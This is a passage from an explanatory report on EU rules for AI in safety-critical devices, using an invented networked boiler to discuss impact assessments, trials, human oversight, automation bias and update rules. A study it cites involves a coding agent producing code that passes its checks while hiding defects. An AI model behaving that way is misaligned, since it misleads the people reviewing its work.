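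The Commission also proposed relaxing Article 22, so that a company could rely on a contract for an automated decision even if a human could have made it. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a draft from two parliamentary committees that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. Several governments want stronger protection for trade secrets under the Data Act. That may be the most harmful proposed change for someone trying to find out why a boiler failed, because the log that explains the accident also records how the maker's model works.

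## Assessing effects on people and obtaining ethical review

A maker with a legal basis for all the data its boiler sends may still have to assess beforehand how the device could affect people. EU law has three procedures for this. They bind different parties, and even a device that could kill someone may need only one of them. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) examines risky processing of personal data. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) examines how certain AI systems affect people's rights. An ethics committee reviews research on people before it starts.

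| | DPIA | FRIA | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must arrange it | The controller | Public bodies and providers of public services; some banks and insurers | Whoever runs the research |
| When | Before high-risk processing of personal data | Before first use of an Annex III system, except critical infrastructure | Before research on people, where a law or an institution's rules demand it |
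| Who decides | The controller, after consulting the regulator if the risk stays high | The deployer, which reports the results to an authority | An independent committee |
| Invented boiler | Required | Not required | Usually not required |
| Insulin pump | Required if the maker collects readings | Not required | Required for clinical investigations |
| Car | Usually required | Not required | Usually not required for road trials |

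### The DPIA, step by step

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. It names three cases: automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. For other processing, the EU's data protection regulators list nine warning signs and say that two are usually enough to require a DPIA. The boiler's occupancy model shows at least four, because it predicts behaviour, monitors homes continuously, covers some vulnerable tenants and uses new technology.

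The maker and the housing association are probably joint controllers, so both are responsible for the DPIA. The same guidelines let the maker of a product write an assessment that its customers can build on, and give smart meters and energy companies as an example. The boiler maker could therefore write the technical parts once for all its customers, and the association would add what it knows about its tenants.

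In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published a draft form for recording a DPIA, its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). It has seven parts, numbered 0 to 6. The entries for the boiler are invented.

| Part | What the controller records | Example from the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Overview | Controllers, processors, launch date, reasons for the DPIA and its scope | Maker and association as controllers, cloud host as processor |
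| 1. Description | Data, purposes, each stage from collection to deletion, equipment used | Hot-water use, occupancy estimates, flame current |
| 2. Analysis | Legal basis for each purpose, retention periods, data quality, protective measures and how far each is in place | Consent for the occupancy model |
| 3. Necessity and proportionality | Harm the processing can do when it works as planned, and less intrusive alternatives | Would a fixed heating timetable do? |
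| 4. Risks | Harm from faults, mistakes and attacks, before and after extra measures | A burglar uses stolen data to find empty flats |
| 5. Consultation | Advice of the data protection officer and, where appropriate, views of the people affected | Comments from the tenants' group |
| 6. Decision | Reject, consult the regulator, approve, or approve on conditions | Approve once the model can no longer hold back alerts |

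Parts 3 and 4 of the form separate two sources of harm, as engineers do. According to the EDPB's *Explainer* (2026), which accompanies the form, part 3 covers risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed", while part 4 covers departures from the design. The alert that the model holds back while the tenant's sister is asleep in flat 212 fits both, because the maker designed the model to silence alerts in empty flats and the model mistook an occupied flat for an empty one. Controllers have to carry the scenarios from both parts into one risk table, so it matters little which part this one starts in.

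The EDPB lets controllers choose their own scoring method. Most multiply likelihood by severity, which can produce odd rankings. As an invented example, suppose the maker scores each from 1 to 5. Staff at the association snooping on a tenant's routine might get 3 for likelihood and 2 for severity, for a score of 6. A suppressed carbon monoxide alert might get 1 and 5, for a score of 5, and would rank below the snooping. The EDPB warns in a footnote that a risk with extremely serious consequences may be unacceptable however rare it is. That is the right correction, but the form leaves the controller to decide what counts as extremely serious. DPIALab, a research group in Brussels, asked the EDPB for more usable criteria for severity, likelihood and acceptable risk.

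If the risk remains high after every measure the controller can find, and it still wants to go ahead, it must consult the data protection regulator. The regulator has eight weeks to give advice, plus six in complex cases, and can forbid the processing. Otherwise the controller approves its own assessment and does not have to publish the result. DPIALab also wanted controllers to involve affected people more systematically and to publish outcomes. Under the draft, a controller that does not ask tenants for their views has to explain why.

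Using the EDPB's DPIA template is voluntary. The public consultation on the draft closed on 9 June. Liebermann (2026), in *EDPB Publishes Draft DPIA Template For Public Consultation*, expects every EU regulator to align its own forms with the template after the consultation.

The main limit of a DPIA for a device like the boiler is that it covers physical injury only if the injury results from processing personal data. The form also refers to risks to "data subjects". The neighbour in flat 213, who could be harmed if carbon monoxide seeps through the wall, is not a data subject because the boiler holds no data about her. The network that sets the air ratio may also use little personal data. A careful DPIA could therefore identify the suppressed alert but miss the update that lowers λ to 1.15.

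### Why the boiler needs no FRIA

The FRIA should be able to fill that gap, since it is about people's rights in general, including the right to life. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, a page that shows the AI Act's original and amended wording, lists what a deployer must describe before it first uses a system:

- the processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
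- the people and groups the system is likely to affect in that setting
- the specific harms they could suffer, given what the provider has disclosed
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, on a form that the Commission's AI Office has to draw up. The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, and has to update the information when it finds that something has changed.

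The third item would be the most useful for the boiler. Only the association knows that one tenant works nights and is asleep at home when the occupancy model predicts an empty flat, or that another can't get out of bed without help. The maker's risk analysis covers tenants only in general.

Yet the association does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 applies only to systems that are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, and the boiler is high-risk because it is a regulated product. The same is true of the insulin pump, even if a public hospital supplies it. Cars and factory robots are even further outside Article 27 because they are Section B products. A district heating company's AI could be an Annex III system, but Article 27 expressly excludes point 2 of that annex, which covers critical infrastructure.

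The association is the kind of deployer that Article 27 covers. The article binds banks that score credit, insurers that price life and health cover, public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, and the Act's recitals list housing among those services. If the association used AI on a city's behalf to decide who qualifies for a subsidised flat, it would probably have to carry out a FRIA, but it does not have to carry one out for AI that could poison a tenant.

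The European Union's July 2026 amendments did not change this, because they reworded only paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 27. Deployers can now refer to their DPIA, or copy parts of it, instead of writing the same thing twice, and the AI Office's form has to allow for that.

Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, traces how the duty became so narrow. The Commission's original proposal did not include it. In 2023 the European Parliament added it for all deployers of high-risk AI, including private ones. Member states objected, and the negotiators limited it mainly to public bodies. Gill-Pedro attributes this limit to states being the main bearers of human rights duties. That explains why private companies were left out, but not why a public hospital should assess its triage software and not its insulin pumps.

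The recital on FRIAs gives no reason for leaving out infrastructure, and Parliament's broad version had already excluded it. The most likely explanation is that legislators saw FRIAs as a check on judgements about individuals, such as who gets a job or a visa, and saw pumps and pipes as a matter for engineers. This view has some merit, because a landlord with no engineers would add little by assessing the same valve a second time. But the case for a FRIA rests on what the deployer knows about the people affected. A landlord can identify who sleeps next to the boiler, and no other procedure requires anyone to ask for that information.

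Gill-Pedro argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so member states and their public authorities may carry out fuller assessments, or assessments the Act doesn't require, and may decide against using a system as a result. On this reading, a city could require its own housing company to assess networked boilers before installing them.

### No right to an explanation either

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that used a high-risk system's output to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 86*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, shows that the amended text still has a gap like the one in Article 27, because the right covers only Annex III systems, excluding those used in critical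 infrastructure.

Excluding critical infrastructure from Article 86's right to an explanation makes sense for most control decisions. People don't need to know why a pump changed speed, and a detailed explanation might help an attacker. The exclusion makes less sense if a heating company relies on an AI system's output to cut off one street in a cold snap to protect the rest of the network. Residents would have good reason to ask why their street was chosen, but they would have no right under Article 86 to be told.

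Article 86 also applies only where the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not already give a right to an explanation, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. Only the GDPR's rules could apply to the boiler, and they are unlikely to cover a flame setting. The tenant's sister could therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation of her poisoning than a customer has to an explanation of a refused loan.

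### When a trial needs consent or an ethics committee

Independent review of research grew out of medicine. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 made voluntary consent a condition of experiments on people, and the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki later added review by a committee. A committee can refuse a study, which makes it a stronger check than a DPIA, where the organisation that wants to go ahead usually decides whether it can.

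Medical devices come under these rules directly. In the EU, a manufacturer that wants to test a new automated insulin pump on patients must apply to run a clinical investigation. A pump that measures glucose and adjusts the dose itself is in the highest risk class, so the national authority must authorise the study. A negative opinion from an ethics committee can also stop it. Patients must be told about the benefits, risks and inconveniences before they consent, and the sponsor must have arrangements to compensate them for injury. In the US, studies of significant-risk devices need approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board, the American name for an ethics committee.

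A boiler isn't a medical device, so a trial of one comes under Article 60 of the AI Act, the provision on testing in real conditions. Digital Policy Alert dates the start of that regime to 2 August 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, a law firm's copy of the provision, sets out the conditions. The maker has to:

- submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority and get its approval, which counts as given after 30 days of silence unless national law rules that out
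- register the test
- obtain informed consent from the people taking part
- protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability
- have qualified people oversee the test
- make sure that anyone can effectively reverse or disregard what the AI decides

Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the maker to delete their personal data. The maker must report serious incidents and either fix the cause at once or suspend the test. The maker is liable for damage under the ordinary rules.

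This list does not include review by an ethics committee. Article 60 preserves any ethical review that other laws require, including by the committees for medical devices, but adds none of its own. A boiler maker could therefore run a trial in 3,400 homes if an authority did not respond within a month, unless national law or a university partner required a review. Until August 2028, it could also sell the boiler under the gas rules alone, without a trial or anyone's consent.

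The consent rules are also weaker than the medical ones. *Article 61*, in RGPD's copy of the Act, requires that participants be told the nature and aims of the test, "the possible inconvenience that may be linked to their participation", their right to refuse, how to have a decision reversed, and a contact at the company. It does not list risk. The worst outcome of a heating trial is death, so a form that described only the inconvenience would be a poor basis for consent, even if it complied with the article. Consent must also be freely given, which is hard to guarantee if the landlord is a partner in the trial.

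Some conditions are hard to apply to a machine that can physically harm people. A condition that decisions be reversible cannot mean undoing the effects of an hour of breathing carbon monoxide. It is more sensibly read as requiring that someone can override the network and return the boiler to a proven setting, and a separate cut-off would help to show this. The right to have data deleted can also bias the safety results. If the household with the one dangerous failure drops out and has its records erased, the remaining records will make the system look safer than it was. The maker should therefore keep an anonymous count of every failure.

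The Act also defines a "subject" as someone who participates in the test. The tenant who signs the consent form is a subject. The sister on the sofa breathes the same air but probably doesn't count as participating, so the researchers probably don't have to ask for her consent. An ordinary battery-powered carbon monoxide alarm in every trial home would protect her better than a consent form, and an ethics committee would probably require one.

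### Trials on public roads

Most of the people put at risk by self-driving car tests have not agreed to take part. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's operator had been watching a phone and that the software had not been designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. Arizona had let Uber test there without any ethics review, and no procedure existed for seeking consent from Herzberg or from anyone who might represent people like her.

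The EU's new rules for such tests are in *Article 60a*, which the Omnibus added for Section B products such as cars and machinery. Member states can choose whether to allow tests, and those that do must adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The company must agree a test plan with the authority. The frameworks keep most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent and the protection of vulnerable participants, but omit the condition that decisions be reversible, which a car can't meet because it can't undo a swerve.

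The consent condition works only because "subject" is defined narrowly, so that passengers and test drivers must consent but pedestrians need not. If the definition included everyone the car might hit, no company could test on a street. Britain's non-binding code of practice for automated vehicle trials takes a different approach to the public, asking organisers to prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version.

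Emergency medicine offers a better model. Patients in cardiac arrest cannot consent to an experimental treatment, so US rules let researchers go ahead without consent under strict conditions. These include consulting the community where the study will take place, publicising the plans and the results, and getting a review board's approval. The same approach could work for a road trial, or for a boiler trial in a block with shared walls. The company would need some time and a few public meetings, and residents might well ask it to keep the test car away from the school at half past three.

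### Voluntary methods and ethics codes

A maker can choose from several methods for assessing effects on people, whether or not a law requires an assessment. The methods differ mainly in how early they start and whom they involve.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society throughout the system's life. It recommends recording the system's purpose, foreseeable misuse, data, setting, affected parties, and likely benefits and harms. Unlike a DPIA, it isn't limited to personal data, so the neighbour in flat 213 would count as an affected party. But it contains no requirements, so a company can't be certified against it.

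IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from a large engineering association, applies earlier, while the design is still open. The team asks the people affected what they value, ranks the answers and turns them into requirements that engineers can test. Tenants would probably say they prefer a false alarm to a missed one. The team would then require that no occupancy estimate delay a carbon monoxide alert, which would have prevented the fault in flat 212 before anyone wrote the code. The method is slow, though, and its results depend on who the team consults.

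The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, adopted its own assessment method, HUDERIA, in 2024 to support its treaty on AI. It begins with an analysis of the context, to decide how much further work a system needs. It then covers consultation, a detailed assessment and a plan for reducing harm. Assessors judge how serious a harm is, how likely it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. Considering reversibility makes a rare but fatal harm less likely to rank below a common nuisance. HUDERIA isn't binding, and it is aimed more at public authorities than at appliance makers.

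South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that offer products with high-impact AI only to "endeavour" to assess the effects on people's basic rights beforehand. Public bodies that buy such products must give priority to those that have been assessed. This preference may achieve more than the duty on companies, since it gives a maker that wants to sell pumps to public hospitals a commercial reason to do the assessment. It would not apply to private purchases, such as a landlord buying boilers.

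Germany's ethics code for automated driving shows that a voluntary document can acquire legal force. An expert commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules in 2017. The rules put human life before property and animals, and they prohibit software from choosing between people by age, sex or other personal features in an unavoidable accident. The commission also stated that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. In 2021 Germany passed a law on driverless vehicles that prohibits weighing lives by personal characteristics. No comparable code exists for home appliances, but the rule on people who are not involved is the more useful one for other devices. For the boiler, it would bar the maker from saving gas by reducing the safety margin for a guest who does not benefit from the lower bill.

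### Do assessments change designs?

The evidence is thin, and most of it concerns software used in offices. The largest recent study in the EU is *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* reports that the agency interviewed 38 suppliers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden who worked on AI for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and social benefits. Van der Have (2025) explains in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* that the agency did the fieldwork in 2024, when the AI Act had only just been adopted and people were unsure what it would require.

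*Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) reports that many interviewees did not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. Many organisations had no structured method beyond data protection and discrimination, and they relied heavily on human oversight to catch other problems. With safety-critical devices, checking only for those two risks would miss carbon monoxide poisoning, which is neither a privacy breach nor, usually, discrimination. Human oversight would not fill the gap, because an engineer watching a dashboard could not respond in time to a flame that changes every second.

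The interviews show what people know and do, but they cannot show whether an assessment made any system safer. That would require comparing similar products with and without an assessment, and the FRIA duty does not apply until December 2027.

Researchers have begun to try out participatory FRIAs. *Proposing PaFRIA* describes a process that its developers revised over several rounds with deployers, affected users and experts. They identified six clusters of tensions during these rounds and turned them into design principles. The study provides evidence about how to involve affected people in a FRIA, but not about whether a deployer would then drop or redesign a system.

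CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* reports that the two human rights organisations consider a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) worth doing only if it informs the decision to deploy, rather than justifying a decision already taken. Courts can sometimes enforce proper assessment. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled that South Wales Police's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for live facial recognition was deficient, because the force had assumed that the technology did not infringe the right to private life and so had not properly assessed the risk.

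In the Netherlands, a legal assessment changed how smart energy meters were introduced. In 2008 the government wanted to make the meters compulsory. The Dutch consumers' association commissioned researchers at Tilburg University to test the bill against the right to private life, and they concluded that forcing households to transmit frequent readings would violate it. The Senate refused to pass the bill in 2009. The version that later became law let households decline the meter or stop it from sending readings automatically.

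No statute required that study, and the organisation promoting the meters didn't write it. It reached people who could still say no, before installers had fitted the meters in millions of homes. For the boiler, the time to say no is before the association signs the purchase contract, and none of the three duties guarantees that anyone will have looked at the whole device by then.

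## Giving people a workable role in oversight

From August 2028, the EU AI Act will require the housing association to assign people to oversee its installed boilers, and the maker to build boilers that they can oversee. Whether those people could prevent a poisoning depends on how much time, information and authority they have, which the Act only partly determines.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

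Article 14 binds the provider. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it runs, through measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider can build these measures into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the design must enable the overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

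- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Recital 73 of the EU AI Act adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override. One example would be a fixed lower limit on the boiler's air ratio λ.

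According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must ensure that the people it assigns to oversight have competence, training, authority and support. Competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 91* page. Article 26 also requires the deployer to follow the maker's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must promptly tell the maker or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and stop using the system.

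If a manager suspects in January that the latest update is faulty, the only way to obey Article 26 is to turn off the heating in 400 flats, and few managers would do that on a suspicion. Managers could realistically stop the AI system if the maker supplied a fallback mode, such as a fixed program that holds λ at 1.30 without a network connection. Article 14 requires a way to halt the system in a safe state but does not require the product to keep working afterwards.

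Neither article covers cars or factory robots. When homeowners buy a boiler themselves, there is no deployer, so oversight depends entirely on what the maker built in. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page shows that the Commission's power to cut back duties already covered by product law extends to Article 14. But gas appliance law has no comparable rule on human oversight, so Article 14 should still apply to boilers.

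Compliance with oversight requirements is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) noted that standards bodies were still writing the standards for testing it, and by October 2026 they had published none that covered oversight. Until they do, an assessor can easily confirm that a device has a stop button but will struggle to confirm that someone would press it in time.

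South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires human management and supervision of high-impact AI. The provision is brief and leaves the details to secondary rules.

### Approving, watching or falling back

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "on the loop", who monitor and step in when something looks wrong. Someone "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall results. A physical device can also go into a safe state without waiting for anyone.

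| Arrangement | Time | Information | Authority | Use in the boiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each act | The act must be able to wait | Evidence that does not come from the model itself | To refuse | Approving the monthly update |
| A person watches and can intervene | The danger must grow more slowly than the person can notice, understand and act | Live readings, and a signal that separates dangerous behaviour from unusual behaviour | To override or stop without asking a superior | Following up a slow rise in carbon monoxide across several flats |
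| The device falls back alone | None at the moment of danger | Afterwards, a record of what triggered the fallback | To restart the device or keep it off | Closing the gas valve |

Nobody could approve every boiler flame setting, because the network picks λ once a second, or about 34.6 million times a day across 400 flats. The monthly update is a much better place for human judgement, since it is one decision and can wait a week. The approver would need the results of the analyser check and the repeated bench tests, because a network's own report that combustion is fine is weak evidence.

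*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains that monitoring and intervening both need expert judgement, so the job usually goes to experts in the field or to people trained to detect AI failures. A lettings manager who checks a dashboard between phone calls has neither the expertise nor the training. The manager would also struggle to interpret the readings, because a low air ratio at four in the morning could mean a blocked intake or just a cold night.

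Automatic fallback without human help suits dangers that develop too fast for people to handle. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator study in which drivers could lie back and sleep while the car drove itself. When the drivers were needed, the car raised the seat and warned them that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. It came to a standstill when the 30 seconds ended. A car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger, but less than a moving car that nobody is driving.

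### One real alarm in a thousand

In a hypothetical example, a centre monitors carbon monoxide alarms in 10,000 homes. One home a year has a real leak, and each home has one false alarm every ten years. To a household, that is a very good alarm, but the centre receives 1,000 false alarms a year and only one real one.

If five people share the work equally, each answers about 200 alarms a year and meets a real leak about once in five years. The whole team sees no real leak in about 37% of years (e^−1, if leaks occur at random). Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.9% of the time. Even diligent staff can end up close to doing this, because they learn from experience that an alarm almost always means a faulty sensor, and almost every careful check takes time and finds nothing.

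Measuring the alarm's overall accuracy would hide how often its alarms are wrong. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports a finding that automated aids below roughly 70 to 75% reliability may leave people worse off than no aid. This alarm gives a wrong signal in a given home on one day in 3,650, so its daily reliability is above 99.9%. But the people at the centre see only the alarms, and 99.9% of those are wrong.

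To make half the alarms real, the maker would have to cut false alarms a thousandfold. A second sensor that confirmed 99% of real leaks and only 1% of false alarms would cut them a hundredfold. The centre would then receive about ten false alarms and one real one a year, and would miss about one leak a century. This calculation assumes that the two sensors go wrong for unrelated reasons, but a smoky barbecue on the balcony could set off both.

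The boiler should close the gas valve as soon as either sensor raises an alarm, and call a person only when both do. The first sensor alone would cause about 1,000 unnecessary shut-offs a year, or one per home every ten years. That is tolerable because shutting off the gas then doesn't depend on a tired person at three in the morning.

### How well people watch machines

*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how automation turns operators from active controllers into passive supervisors of systems that very rarely fail. These operators seldom intervene, but their interventions are critically important. Most of the measurements come from cars, where a lapse of seconds can be fatal.

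Some cars warn the driver when they need help. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers take to resume control. In one analysis of 520 cases, mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. The average is a poor basis for design because the times have a long tail of slow drivers. The studies suggested giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds of warning. If the warning comes much earlier, a driver who sees no danger may take it for a false alarm.

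Real cars do not always give drivers that much time. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued takeover requests an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane. Hardly any driver could act on such a late warning, but there would be a record that the car had issued it.

A system that fails without warning is a harder case. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examined two crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es in early 2024. In San Antonio, a Mach-E travelling at almost 75 mph hit a stationary Honda, killing the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Mach-E's driver had looked at the road for a total of one second, in three glances. The car's monitoring camera still rated him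 attentive because every glance at the road reset its timer. He later told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road".

Eight days later, another Ford killed two people in Philadelphia. Its driver was impaired, probably using a phone, and driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Investigators found that the camera recorded drivers as looking through the windscreen when they held a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

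The NTSB wants US regulators to require driver-monitoring cameras that add up short glances and can distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, already rewards cars that warn drivers who look away for a total of ten seconds in any thirty-second period, and that reset the count only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. A system that met this standard should have warned the San Antonio driver.

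But this rule may not be enough. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) built it into a driving simulator in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. Across two studies, 45 people each made five 25-minute city drives over about two weeks in a car that steered and braked for them, then faced a failure that the car did not announce. In the first study, where the car had handled everything until then, 86% of drivers intervened late and two (9%) crashed. In the second, the car had sometimes reached its limits and asked the driver to take over, and those drivers stayed more attentive and intervened better. The size of the difference is uncertain because each study used different people and simulator drivers face no real danger. Still, the results suggest that occasional practice at taking over helps drivers in a way that a camera can't.

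People can also watch a hazard without understanding that they need to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 76 of the 106 drivers on a test track supervised a reliable automated car for half an hour before it failed to avoid an object in its lane. Of those 76, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. They had received reminders to supervise and an explanation of the system's limits, but still expected the car to steer around the object. This is awkward for Article 14, which, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe, requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias.

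People have much more time when they check an AI's finished work, but similar lapses occur. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code that passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants usually spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while feeling very confident. A recent failure seemed to sharpen their attention briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 problems that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and programming differs from boiler maintenance, but the person approving a boiler update sees a similar file in which every test has passed.

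The evidence on automation bias is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that people act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag, but that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and accountability. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer, while all four that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own work. This is encouraging for gas engineers who review flue readings, but less so for drivers, whose attention lapses even though their own lives are at risk.

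### The Tempe crash and the moral crumple zone

When a supervisor misses a failure, people tend to blame the supervisor. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies work with automated systems, calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

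The best-known case since then is the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe that killed Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and was streaming a television show on a phone. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier path each time. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it detected that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

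Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving. It had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and it rarely reviewed video of its drivers, though it could. The National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

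Prosecutors said in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Tempe only partly fits Elish's account. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible for something. It was unfair to do so while no prosecutor charged anyone for the several Uber decisions that had left one bored person as the last safeguard. The Philadelphia crash is a weaker example because its driver, who faces a charge of homicide while driving under the influence, according to Newsday, chose to drive while impaired. A few famous accidents also cannot show how often blame falls this way.

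A manager could easily be blamed for the boiler system's mistake. In flat 212, the system advised that the service could wait until spring, and a manager clicked "agree". If the boiler poisons someone in February, the manager's name will be in the log next to the decision, even though the manager saw only a recommendation and had no flue reading to check it against. Lawmakers can limit this risk, as Britain has for self-driving cars by giving the person in the driver's seat immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

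### When a named person is a real safeguard

Uber's response to the fatal crash in Tempe is evidence that a human overseer can be more than someone to blame, contrary to what critics of human oversight sometimes conclude. When Uber resumed tests on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept the emergency braking on and monitored its drivers more closely. These changes gave the driver a job that a person could do, and Uber could have made them before the crash.

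*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a useful test called "tracing": the system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. An engineer at the maker who has a week to review an update and can block it passes the test. A manager who gets a message at night that λ has fallen to 0.98 in one flat fails it, so the safety plan should not rely on that manager to protect against carbon monoxide.

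A workable arrangement for the association might be to let each boiler close its gas valve automatically and have a qualified gas engineer, employed or under contract, review every shut-off within a day with the model version and sensor readings to hand. The engineer could switch all 400 boilers to the fixed program without asking finance first, and the association would agree in writing not to penalize them for precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Article 26's requirements of authority and "necessary support" can reasonably be read to cover all of this, though the Act doesn't say so explicitly.

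The engineer also needs practice, since real leaks are rare. Airport security staff get it from systems that insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. The monitoring centre for 10,000 homes could similarly insert one test alarm a week. With two sensors filtering the false alarms, staff would receive about 63 alarms a year, including the tests, and 53 of them would call for a full response. Staff must not be able to recognise a test until they have finished responding, or they will start to assume every alarm is a test. If they handle all 52 of a year's tests properly, the centre can be 95% confident that they would mishandle fewer than about 6% of similar alarms.

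## Updating, monitoring and recalling devices in use

The gas engineer who reviews the housing association's boilers sees only part of what happens to them. The maker writes the updates, stores readings from every boiler and can compare flats. EU law therefore places most post-sale duties on the maker. Before each update, the maker has to work out whether the boiler will still count as the product that the notified body approved.

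### When an update makes a new product

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the boilers stay in the same flats with the same landlord, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The EU AI Act's definition covers only unplanned changes that affect compliance or the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page is slightly broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system.

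Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, traces the idea of a substantial change to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. As a rule of thumb, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, or creates or increases a hazard, so that the product needs new protection. The maker does not have to repeat tests on anything the change does not affect. For example, after changing the air ratio λ, it would retest combustion but not water pressure.

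Applied to the invented boiler, the test probably gives these results:

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| A patch closes a hole in the network software | No, combustion stays the same |
| Monthly retraining keeps λ between 1.25 and 1.40, as planned | No |
| An update lowers λ from 1.30 to 1.15 | Yes, unless the original assessment covered 1.15 |
| The association picks "economy" from the maker's menu | No, if the maker assessed that setting |
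| The occupancy model starts holding back carbon monoxide alerts | Yes, this creates a new hazard |
| An add-on lets the boiler double as a smoke alarm | Yes, this changes the intended purpose |

A maker could try to avoid the rule by lowering λ by 0.01 a month. No single step would look substantial, but after 15 months the boiler's λ would be 1.15. The definition compares a change with the initial assessment, not with last month's version, so an authority should add the steps together.

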